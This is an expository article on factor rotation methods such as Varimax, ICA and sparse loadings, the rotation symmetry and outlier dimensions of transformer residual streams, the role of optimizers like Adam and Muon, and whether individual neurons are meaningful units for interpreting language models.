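Rohe and Zeng tried the method on 300,000 *New York Times* articles, recording which of 102,660 words appeared in each. They computed 50 principal components and discarded twelve that a few articles dominated. The sizes of the remaining components dropped after the eighth, so they rotated the first eight. Plots of the unrotated components showed streaks at various angles, and after Varimax the streaks lay along the axes.

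The streaks are good evidence that this cloud is not round, but weaker evidence that the axes correspond to topics, because outliers also produce high kurtosis. A component that is nonzero in only one of 300,000 articles has a kurtosis of nearly 300,000. Rohe and Zeng had to remove similar components before rotating.

Rohe and Zeng (2023) later offered a better test in *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference*, the journal version of the paper, using citations among 22,688 academic journals. They fitted ten factors to the citations and then looked for words common in the titles of each factor's leading journals. One factor's words were "medicine, surgery, clinical", another's were "geology, earth, geological", and a third's were "oral, dentistry, dental". Because the fit did not use the titles, this agreement is hard to explain unless the axes follow real divisions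 between disciplines.

The meaning of an axis still depended on the number of axes. With ten factors, the *Annals of Probability* scored highest on mathematics. With fifty, it joined the statistics journals in a "probability and statistics" factor, and with a hundred, this factor split in two. Rohe and Zeng think that no single number of factors is correct and that the choice depends on the analyst's purpose.

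In the published discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper, the mathematician Marianna Pensky showed that a kurtosis barely above 3 is not much help in finding the axes in practice. She simulated noise-free data from two factors. When the kurtosis was 9, increasing the data from 100 rows to 500 reduced the typical error in a factor value from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.08. When the kurtosis was 3.25, the same increase reduced the error only from 0.34 to 0.30. In theory, unlimited data would give the right axes, but a nearly round cloud can require an enormous amount of data.

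### Assuming sparse loadings instead

Data can also single out one set of axes without assuming anything about the distribution of the factors, which may be Gaussian and may correlate. In *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022) prove that if each measured variable depends on at most one factor, the true loadings have the smallest possible sum of absolute values. No other axes give the same sum, apart from changes of order and sign.

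The four imaginary tests from the psychologists' dispute show how this works. With a general factor and a contrast, the absolute loadings add up to 4 × (0.7 + 0.5) = 4.8. They add up to 3.96 with verbal and mathematical axes at right angles, and to 3.44 with oblique axes through the two pairs of tests. The criterion therefore selects the oblique axes using only the correlations. This selection depends on the assumption that each test draws on only one ability, which the correlations can't confirm.

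*Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker assumption. Some variables may depend on several factors, but for each factor, the variables that depend on it alone must outnumber the mixed variables pointing in any one direction. This makes precise the earlier worry about arithmetic word problems, which need reading and calculation equally. A battery with two purely verbal and two purely mathematical tests can include one word-problem test, but adding a second breaks the condition.

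Cui and colleagues also prove that Varimax and similar smooth criteria are biased in many such cases, however much data there is. A smooth symmetric criterion is flat at zero, so moving a zero loading slightly barely changes it, and the large loadings determine the final angle. Suppose three tests load 1 on the first factor only, three load 1 on the second only, and a seventh loads 0.8 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Varimax then tilts the axes by about 1.3 degrees, which turns true zeros into loadings of about 0.02. An error of this size would rarely change the name of a factor, but it does invalidate confidence intervals, because the bias can be as large as the sampling error and cannot be estimated from the data.

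### Independent components and nonlinear mixing

Engineers arrived at Maxwell's idea from a different problem. If two people talk in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) tries to recover the voices from the recordings. As the statistician Peter Hoff explained in the discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper, ICA first makes the recordings uncorrelated with equal variances, which leaves only a rotation to find. It then chooses the rotation that makes the estimated sources as far from Gaussian as possible. At most one source may be Gaussian, because two would form a round cloud in their own plane. ICA can measure distance from a Gaussian in ways that don't rely on high kurtosis, so it can also find the sides of the square that Varimax gets wrong.

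All of this requires linear mixing. If the mixing can be nonlinear, independence no longer determines the sources, and Maxwell's exception shows why. For two independent sources with any continuous distributions, replacing each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile makes the cloud round. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees then leaves two independent Gaussian coordinates. Reversing the percentile step gives two independent variables with the same distributions as the original sources, including their kurtosis, although each now depends on both sources. Someone who sees only a nonlinear mixture cannot tell which pair is the original.

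This matters for neural networks because they are nonlinear. Extra information can help recover the sources. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) cites earlier work that recovers them up to a linear map, and stronger results for sources that change gradually over time. An experiment that changed only one source would also be informative, because it would usually change both of the scrambled variables.

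### What labels and energy costs can determine

Zhou and Klindt study labels as the extra information. In their model, hidden variables z produce an input, such as an image, through an unknown nonlinear function that loses no information. A network turns the input into activations h, and a linear readout turns h into a probability for each label. Zhou and Klindt assume that the log of the ratio between any two labels' true probabilities is a weighted sum of the hidden variables.

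In the network, the same log-ratio is a weighted sum of activations. A perfectly trained network gets every probability right, so the two weighted sums must agree on every input. With enough different labels, this forces the activations to be a linear function of the hidden variables in the directions that the readout uses, but leaves them unconstrained in other directions. The result also requires at least as many units as hidden dimensions that affect the labels. With fewer units, the best network is generally nonlinear.

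The theorem explains how a nonlinear network could end up with linear features, but part of the linearity comes from assuming that the true log-ratios are linear. It also does not determine the axes, since any linear mixture of the hidden variables would work equally well.

Zhou and Klindt add two requirements to fix the axes. Activations can't be negative, and among equally accurate networks, training selects the one with the lowest energy, meaning the smallest average squared activation. They prove that each unit then encodes exactly one hidden variable.

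Two hidden variables with exponential distributions, each with mean 1 and variance 1, show why. A unit that copies one of them has an energy, or average squared activation, of 1 + 1² = 2. A unit that computes their sum divided by √2 also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.41, so its energy is 3. A unit that computes their difference divided by √2 has an energy of only 1, so the total energy of the sum and difference units is 4, the same as for two units that each copy one variable. The two pairs therefore can't be told apart by energy alone. But the difference is sometimes negative, so the ban on negative activations rules out the difference unit, and without that unit, mixing the variables always uses more energy than copying them.

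The full list of assumptions is long:

- the hidden variables are never negative and, within each label, are independent and exponentially distributed;
- every label is equally common and has the same conditional entropy, a measure of how spread out its hidden variables are;
- there are exactly as many units as hidden variables;
- the total variance of the activations within labels is fixed;
- training reaches the best possible solution.

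In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, moderate departures from an exponential distribution, independence or equal entropy weakened the alignment only slightly, but hidden variables that could be negative weakened it substantially. The theorem is therefore most relevant to neurons whose nonlinearity sets negative values to zero. It doesn't apply to a transformer's residual stream, whose entries can be negative, or to a layer that represents more features than it has neurons.

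Zhou and Klindt have a separate theorem for features that outnumber the dimensions, and it relies on sparsity. It assumes that at most k hidden variables are active at a time, and that no combination of 2k or fewer cancels out in the measurements on which the labels depend. Two different sets of active variables can then never produce the same measurements, so anyone who knows the mixing can recover the variables exactly. Learning the mixing from activations is harder. In simulations, a method that had to learn it produced variables that correlated at about 0.86 with the true ones when only one was active at a time, and the match was notably worse when more were active.

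Zhou and Klindt also looked for signs of such alignment in real networks, where nobody knows the true hidden variables. They predicted that neurons with a high interpretability score would have close counterparts in other networks. This held for all twelve ordered pairs of four vision models, and more weakly for three small, older language models. In two macaques the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't test its assumptions, and interpretable neurons could match across networks for other reasons.

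### Are concepts in text independent and sparse?

Concepts in text are often not independent. Standard topic models describe a document by each topic's share of it, and since the shares add up to one, a document with a larger share of politics has less left for other topics. Rohe and Zeng avoid this by modelling amounts instead of shares, with document lengths that vary in a particular way that makes the amounts independent. But related subjects still occur together. In their citation data, many journals score highly on both medicine and cell biology. Rohe and Zeng point out that independence is sufficient but not necessary for their method, and that moderately correlated factors usually keep their streaks.

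However, strong dependence between the coordinates can move the axes. Suppose a model represents how favourable a review is and how formal it is, each as −1, 0 or 1. In 90% of reviews both are zero. In 8% they are both 1 or both −1, equally often. In another 1% only the favourable coordinate is nonzero, and in the last 1% only the formal one is, with either sign equally likely. Varimax on the standardised components returns the two diagonals, "courteous praise" and the contrast between favourable and formal. These axes pass every check so far, with kurtoses of about 11 and 50 and values of zero in 90% and 98% of reviews. They also give a sparser description than the original axes, with 0.12 nonzero coordinates per review instead of 0.18. The data do form a streak along "courteous praise", but it reflects which qualities reviewers tend to combine.

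Sparsity is easier to defend, at least for specific subjects. Rohe and Zeng's table of newspaper articles and words has roughly one nonzero entry per thousand, and most articles have nothing to do with a given subject such as dentistry. Other properties, such as formality, are present to some degree in nearly every sentence. If these degrees follow a bell curve, kurtosis will not help to find the axis. Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap in their framework is whether a true sparse process lies behind the data, and they suspect that no amount of data or theory will settle this.

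An analyst who interprets a rotated axis as a real underlying quantity has to assume that the subspace has the right number of dimensions, that the underlying quantities add linearly within it, and that they are clearly non-Gaussian and close to independent in the dataset. An analyst who relies on sparse loadings doesn't need to assume non-Gaussianity or independence, but has to assume that enough of the measured variables each depend on only one factor.

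Some of this can be tested. If the rotated coordinates are independent and at most one is Gaussian, that is strong evidence for these axes, because no other axes in the subspace can have independent coordinates. Checking correlations is not enough. In the review example, the rotated coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent, because the contrast is nonzero only when "courteous praise" is nonzero too. An analyst who noticed this would know not to trust the axes. Even axes that pass the test describe the model's activations on only one collection of texts. The same network could yield different axes on reviews whose writers were as often rude as polite in their praise.

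## Do the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream mean anything?

A computer stores each activation vector as a list of numbers, so the vector comes with a default set of axes. A residual stream with 1,280 dimensions has 1,280 coordinates, and interpretation would be much easier if coordinate 207, say, stood for something. The transformer architecture gives no reason to expect this, because of the rotation symmetry mentioned earlier.

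### Rotating a working model

Let h be the residual stream vector at one position and R a rotation, so that R′R is the identity matrix. Three edits to the weights turn every h into Rh without affecting the output:

1. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by R. A token that used to enter as e now enters as Re, and a layer that used to add Wm now adds RWm, where m is whatever the layer computed internally. The new sum is Re + RWm = R(e + Wm), which is the old sum rotated.
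2. Replace every matrix V that reads from the stream with VR′. Applied to a rotated vector, it gives VR′Rh = Vh, which is what the layer received before.
3. Do the same to the unembedding U, the final matrix that turns the stream into a score for each token. The scores are UR′Rh = Uh, as before.

Attention and neurons receive only the outputs of the reading matrices, so nothing inside the layers changes. The rotation must be the same throughout the model because all the layers add to one running sum. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, calls this an exact invariance under a coupled rotation of every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms the cancellation numerically to about 14 decimal places and shows that rotating the activations without adjusting the matrices changes the function.

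Normalisation complicates the argument slightly. Before a layer reads the stream, RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, which is its length divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. Rotation preserves length, so this division gives the same result in any rotated axes. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, which does depend on the axes. For example, the division turns the book review vector (3, 1) into (1.34, 0.45). Scales of 2 and 1 then turn it into (2.68, 0.45), which is (2.21, −1.58) in axes turned by 45 degrees. If we turn the axes first, the divided vector has coordinates (1.26, −0.63), and the same scales give (2.53, −0.63), a different vector. Multiplying the scales into the next reading matrix before rotating solves this, because RMSNorm then only does the division.

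LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate. This singles out one direction by removing the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), but the subtraction is linear, so neighbouring matrices can absorb it too. Without any normalisation, R could be any invertible matrix, including one that changes angles.

Engineers rotate models to reduce the error from quantisation, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values. If one coordinate is 100 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, 16 evenly spaced values from −100 to 100 are about 13 apart, and most of the differences among the small coordinates disappear. A suitable rotation in 4,096 dimensions spreads the large value out, so that it adds only about 1.6 to the size of each coordinate. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) rotated the 70-billion-parameter model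 Llama 2 in this way. With weights and activations in four bits, the model kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks.

### What makes a basis privileged

Neurons allow much less freedom in the choice of axes. In the book review example, rotating the axes before a nonlinear step changed the result, and later weights can't generally undo that. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists the changes that a layer of ReLU neurons, which set negative values to zero, does allow. We can reorder the neurons, or double one neuron's input weights and halve its output weights. These changes relabel or stretch the axes without rotating them.

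An architecture privileges a basis if the remaining weights can't compensate for a rotation. They can't in a neuron layer, so the neurons form a privileged basis in any trained network. They can in the residual stream, so if its coordinates turn out to be special, training must have made them so.

Attention heads have a similar freedom. A head compares a query vector with key vectors through inner products, so rotating queries and keys together changes nothing. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) removed some of this freedom by adding randomly sampled, unlearned biases to the queries and values, which created preferred directions that the architecture otherwise lacks. In models with 124 million parameters, this substantially improved the results of simple optimizers, and some heads came to amplify recognisable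 classes of tokens.

### Anthropic's outlier dimensions

Training turned out to create preferred directions by accident. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain residual stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In 2023, Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Chris Olah of Anthropic asked why such large values would line up with individual coordinates. If features lie in arbitrary directions, a large feature should contribute only about 3% (1/√1280) of its size to each of 1,280 coordinates.

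In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual dimensions, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions. These were coordinates whose absolute value exceeded 6 at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

They also devised a test that needs no threshold. It treats the 1,280 coordinates of one token's activation vector as a sample and calculates the sample's kurtosis. The coordinates of a random direction in many dimensions look like independent Gaussian draws, apart from the vector's overall length, and sums of such vectors look Gaussian too. So if every feature has a random direction, the kurtosis should average about 3 over many tokens. The measured values were far higher, but they fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations.

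This kurtosis is computed across the coordinates of a single vector, whereas the kurtosis in Varimax is computed along one axis across many data points. Suppose one coordinate is 30 for every token, while the other 1,279 vary like Gaussians with variance one. The kurtosis across the coordinates of each vector is about 219, even though the large coordinate never varies and so has no tails across the data. Conversely, a rare feature stored along a random direction has heavy tails across the data, but the coordinates of each vector can still have a kurtosis of 3. The Anthropic test therefore detects special coordinates but doesn't measure whether any feature is sparse. The researchers also warned that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that no basis is privileged.

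Next they tested whether LayerNorm was the cause by replacing it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single scale for the whole vector, which made the architecture invariant to rotation. The model performed just as well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier, so LayerNorm was not responsible.

Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might favour keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates. Rotating the trained RMSNorm model changed its loss by much less than the loss varies between random seeds. The researchers then trained two new models with fixed random rotations built in, and both learned as well as the original. The "shared rotation" model applied one rotation whenever a layer read from the stream and reversed it whenever a layer wrote back. The "independent rotations" model used a different rotation for each read and write.

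In both models, the kurtosis in the residual stream itself was almost exactly 3. But in the shared rotation model, the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated axes in which the layers computed. With independent rotations, the tails in those axes were slight and appeared mainly in early layers. The outliers followed the axes in which the computer stored the weight matrices, and they grew large only when all the layers used the same axes.

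### Adam and other optimizers

These results pointed to Adam, the standard optimizer, which treats each stored weight separately. Adam keeps running averages of a weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this reduces each gradient entry to its sign. A gradient of (3, 1) produces a step along (1, 1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41), and Adam steps along (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. Adam's step therefore depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps along the gradient, so it makes the same move in any axes.

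Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that the Adam optimizer gives the residual stream its privileged basis because they had ruled out the other explanations they considered. They stated that they had not proved this, since they hadn't trained a model without Adam and some unknown mechanism could have contributed.

Later experiments compared Adam with SGD. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, the kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 3 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced OrthoAdam and tested it on 130-million-parameter models. OrthoAdam rotates the gradients into fixed random axes, makes Adam's calculation there and rotates the result back. Their baseline also used a single normalisation scale and a softmax (the function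 that sets attention weights) modified to let a head attend to nothing.

| Training setup | Mean kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 140 |
| RMSProp (also adjusts each weight separately) | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam, separate RMSNorm scale for each coordinate | 381 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 323 |

The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam is the best evidence that Adam is the cause, because OrthoAdam keeps the adaptive steps and changes only the axes in which it calculates them, while SGD differs from Adam in many ways. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) adds evidence that the effect is graded, since kurtosis grew more slowly with a lower learning rate or a larger value of the small constant in Adam's denominator. Increasing that constant brings Adam's steps closer to those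 of plain gradient descent.

The last two rows of the table show that Adam isn't the only cause. Separate normalisation scales are an obvious alternative, since they act on each coordinate individually. The softmax result is more puzzling because softmax acts on attention scores, which don't depend on the choice of axes for the residual stream. Some other part of the training must therefore have distinguished the coordinates.

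Some newer models train most of their weights with an optimizer other than Adam. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2's developers pretrained the trillion-parameter model with a variant of the Muon optimizer. Muon handles a weight matrix's gradient as a whole. It writes the gradient as UΣV′, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ gives the amount of stretching along each, and then steps along UV′. If the residual stream rotates by R, the gradient of a matrix that writes to it becomes RUΣV′ and the step becomes RUV′, so the step rotates with the stream.

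Switching from Adam to Muon does little by itself to remove the outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon. The Muon run still used Adam for the token embeddings and kept a separate normalisation scale for each coordinate. With a single scale and an extra learned matrix that mixes the embeddings' coordinates, excess kurtosis fell to 0.04. The team then trained such a model on a trillion tokens, and no outliers appeared.

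Switching to Muon only for fine-tuning also has little effect. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and nearly the same on two. Together, the experiments suggest that special coordinates can arise from any part of training that handles coordinates one at a time. Current training methods commonly produce special coordinates, but a transformer can work well without them.

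### A privileged coordinate need not be meaningful

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that an outlier dimension must represent something important. The paper examines the most extreme outliers, which occur mainly at a single position in the text, usually the first token. This position tends to be an *attention sink*, which attention heads attend to when no other token is relevant.

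In one of their small models, the largest coordinate at this position was number 207. When they trained the same architecture on the same data with a different random seed, it was number 263. Three versions of Pythia-410m, an openly available language model, had no coordinates in common among their top three. Within each run, though, the largest coordinates were settled early. In one version, the eventual top three held their places from about step 4,000 of 143,000. Some coordinates evidently have to fill this role, but which ones do is a matter of chance.

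The top three coordinates were also the same across ten unrelated passages. A coordinate that is large regardless of the text carries little information about it. Kaul and colleagues had already suggested that outlier coordinates are products of the optimizer and don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input.

These coordinates are still useful to the model. Partway through the training of Pythia-410m, removing any one of the top three coordinates reduced attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three reduced it by 0.08. They seem to share a job that concerns how the model computes more than what the text is about. McClendon and colleagues also found how Adam could keep such coordinates large. The gradients supporting them were about a hundred times too weak to offset weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, but Adam divides gradients by their typical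 size, and this amplified them enough to offset it. This explains how a group of large coordinates persists, but not why some survive while others collapse.

A meaningful direction also need not be privileged. If a model stores "favourable" along some arbitrary direction and later layers read it from there, that direction has meaning in the model even though no coordinate lines up with it.

### Separately trained models

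If most residual stream axes are arbitrary, separately trained models should end up with different ones. McCann, an independent researcher, tested this in May 2026 on a 104,000-parameter transformer that processes nested brackets and on nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with 512 residual dimensions. The versions differ only in their random seeds.

McCann ran the same text through two versions of the model and found the rotation that brought their activations closest together (an orthogonal Procrustes fit). The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with about 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. They were also no closer than random rotations to a reordering of the coordinates. Although these models had a few privileged coordinates, most of what they represented evidently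 did not line up with single coordinates.

To test the fit, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one version's activations and used it to reconstruct another's. In most layers, the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation. When McCann first applied the fitted rotation to the activations, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of their variance.

This does not show that the models are rotated copies of each other. In the bracket model, the autoencoder also explained 94–98% of the variance of random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariances as real activations. Good reconstruction therefore shows mainly that the rotation lined up the overall shapes of the two activation distributions. A better test is whether the same autoencoder entries become active on the same tokens. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, a clear improvement but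 far from a match. In the bracket models, even an extensive search for the best alignment left the weights quite different.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotation. Autoencoders trained separately on different Pythia versions had dictionary directions that matched with an average cosine above 0.9 before any rotation was applied. If one model's features were a randomly rotated copy of the other's, corresponding directions should be nearly perpendicular. McCann explains the match by proposing that only the directions used to rebuild activations agree, while the weights used to read them do not. This does not resolve the conflict, because the directions used for rebuilding have to add up to activations that are themselves rotated.

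*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) provides some independent support for the basic finding. Oskin trained 125-million-parameter models from different seeds and aligned two of them by their unembeddings. In the middle layers, the two models' directions for the same concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, as for unrelated models. If the models had differed only by one overall rotation, aligning the unembeddings would have aligned the concepts as well. So the arbitrariness seems to go beyond the exact symmetry, and the axes in the middle layers seem to be partly independent of those at the output. McCann's results are compatible with this, because each layer had its own fitted rotation.

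Oskin also picked a random basis before training and pushed the middle layers to keep their coordinates uncorrelated in it. The models learned to use that basis and performed as well as before. Nobody has yet reported such comparisons for models with tens of billions of parameters, but at these small scales, knowing a direction's coordinates in one model doesn't help you find the corresponding direction in another.

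### Interpretation without coordinates

One response is to require that interpretations not depend on the choice of coordinates. The most general version of this proposal allows any smooth, reversible change of coordinates at each layer, even a nonlinear one, with the functions between layers adjusted to match. A structure counts as real only if every such change preserves it. For example, if 512 numbers in one layer affect the next layer only through 22 numbers computed from them, this is true in all coordinate systems. These changes also preserve topological facts, such as whether the activations that produce a given output form one loop or two.

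The main objection is that too little structure survives a change of coordinates. Near any one activation, a layer behaves approximately like a matrix, and changing the coordinates before and after the layer can turn that matrix into any other of the same rank. Some choice of coordinates always makes the connections between layers sparse, so we would learn nothing from finding sparse connections, yet many methods for choosing axes rely on some form of sparsity.

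The proposal also allows more freedom than real networks have. Neurons apply their nonlinear functions to particular coordinates, and a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so text positions are not interchangeable with arbitrary mixtures of positions. Discarding this information would make little sense.

A more modest requirement is that claims about the residual stream should hold under rotations that leave the model's function unchanged. Claims about principal components meet this requirement because the components rotate with the activations. So do claims about a steering vector calculated as the difference between two average activations. A claim about coordinate 207 fails unless it is about what training did to that coordinate. Claims based on a linear probe also fail if the fitting method favors weights with few nonzero entries, since the number of nonzero entries depends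 on the axes.

Directions in the activations can also be significant because of how they relate to the weights. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, proposes that the model's prediction defines a privileged frame of reference, anchored by the unembedding vector of the predicted token. This vector rotates with everything else, so the proposal meets the modest requirement.

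The evidence that this anchor is special is mixed. The anchor lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations vary most, which Guda found striking. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about one degree of perpendicular, so the anchor is closer to those directions than chance would predict. Guda also removed the anchor's component and scrambled the activations within the few remaining directions of greatest variance. The generated text usually changed at the first or second token, compared with about the twenty-third after scrambling a random subspace. However, scrambling these directions also disturbs the activations more, because they carry the most variance.

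The modest requirement does not settle what to call a direction. It rules out names that depend on how a computer stores the vector, but "favourable" and "courteous praise" both meet it because both directions rotate with the model. Choosing between them takes evidence about the texts or about how later layers use the activations.

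## Are single neurons better units of meaning than other directions?

We have more reason to expect meaning in neurons than in the coordinates of the residual stream, because a layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This privileges the neurons' axes, but outlier dimensions show that a privileged axis need not carry much information about the text. People can also easily find some meaning in almost any direction. The useful test is therefore whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions in the same layer, either random or learned by a second model.

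In many current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums, g and u, of the residual stream's entries. Its activation is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)). SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative, so g acts as a gate on u. If u = −2, the activation is about −9.9 when g = 5 and about 0.07 when g = −5. The layer multiplies the activation by the neuron's *output vector*, which stays fixed after training, and adds the result to the residual stream.

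Each neuron therefore has two *poles*. Strong positive activations add the output vector and strong negative ones add its opposite, and the two can mean different things. Zhou and Klindt's theorem about units that each encode one variable doesn't cover such neurons, because it requires activations that are never negative.

### Early comparisons with random directions

The first comparisons seemed to conflict. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random directions in image networks were as interpretable as single units. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues found that rotating a layer eliminated many of its concept detectors, which suggests that the original axes were special.

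Both can be right, because a random direction can pass a weak test. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and there are 100 categories of image, each of which activates its own ten neurons at strength 1. A random direction of length one gives each neuron a weight of about 0.03, positive or negative. An image's projection onto the direction is the sum of its category's ten weights, typically about 0.1 in size. The highest of the 100 sums will probably be around 0.25. If it belongs to dogs, the images that activate the direction most will all be of dogs, and someone who looks only at those images will conclude that the direction detects dogs.

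But about half of the other categories also have positive projections onto the direction, and some are nearly as large, whereas a neuron from the dog category responds only to dogs. Telling the direction and the neuron apart requires looking at the whole range of activations, and much of the current dispute about language models concerns how far down that range to look.

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI scored explanations of neurons, random directions and optimised directions in a language model. An optimised direction is a harder comparison than a random one, but the search gives it an advantage because the best of many candidates will score well partly by luck. Target rotation could similarly find a hypothesised factor in noise. The neurons did badly in absolute terms. Nick Cammarata recalls in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the project found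 about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known example, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) described neurons as the most natural computational units of a network but not natural units for human understanding. In the small one-layer language model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the study's rubric. According to Cammarata, that score means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

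The leading explanation was superposition. Suppose two neurons represent five features, with directions spaced evenly around a circle at (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The first neuron's activation then changes with all five features, so it looks polysemantic. A later layer can still detect the feature at (1, 0) by projecting onto that direction and ignoring values below 0.5, because its two neighbours project at only 0.31. But if both neighbours are present, their activations add up to (0.62, 0), and the layer wrongly detects the feature at (1, 0). The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a small Anthropic network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

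Many researchers moved away from studying single neurons because superposition makes each neuron's mixture of features arbitrary. Suppose two neurons represent five features as five directions. Rotating all five directions by 20 degrees preserves the angles between them, and the scheme works as well as before if no nonlinear function acts on the individual neurons. But each neuron now responds to a different mixture of features. Studying these mixtures would reveal little about the model's concepts, so researchers trained sparse autoencoders to find the features instead.

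Cammarata, who helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition, now thinks the field misread it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, recounts the new explanation that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. Another early example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Superposition requires later neurons to recover the car feature from that combination, but Cammarata reports that none do.

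The retrained image models are better evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata judged that 99–100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Under superposition, a network with fewer neurons should mix more unrelated features in each neuron. The small versions had coarser neurons instead, such as a single car neuron that covered many kinds of car. These are one researcher's judgments about image models, from an essay presented as a working hypothesis, so the claim that neurons are good units of meaning in language models needs its own evidence.

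### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many units a model needs for a particular behaviour. A *circuit* is a small set of units that accounts for the behaviour. The researchers used subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents", and measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs.

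They tested each circuit in two ways. *Faithfulness* is the share of the score difference that remains when every unit outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation. *Completeness* is the share that remains when only the circuit's own units are fixed at their averages, and it should be close to zero. Both shares are measured relative to a baseline in which all units are fixed. For example, if the difference is 4 in the intact model, 0 at the baseline and 3.8 with only the units outside the circuit fixed, faithfulness is 0.95.

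Arora and colleagues chose the units by multiplying the change in each unit's activation between paired sentences ("The parents" and "The parent") by an estimate of how strongly that unit affects the score difference. Their preferred estimation method, RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations that hold for the given sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, about 200 were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. This made the neuron circuits about as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Using neurons also avoids the autoencoder's error, which is the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct.

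Earlier studies made neurons look worse by using the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as their baseline. These are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. With an older method of estimating effects, circuits built from these output coordinates were about a hundred times larger than circuits built from neuron activations. Only one matrix separates the activations from the output, so the difference in size is good evidence that neurons are much better axes than the residual stream's coordinates for describing this behaviour.

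Sparse circuits do not show that neurons have clear meanings. A neuron that helps with verb agreement could do something unrelated in other texts, as superposition predicts. Arora and colleagues' other task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, gives more direct evidence about meaning. Small sets of neurons encoded intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

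### Does a neuron have one job?

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many also respond to a few related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and the other 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these inputs were unrelated.

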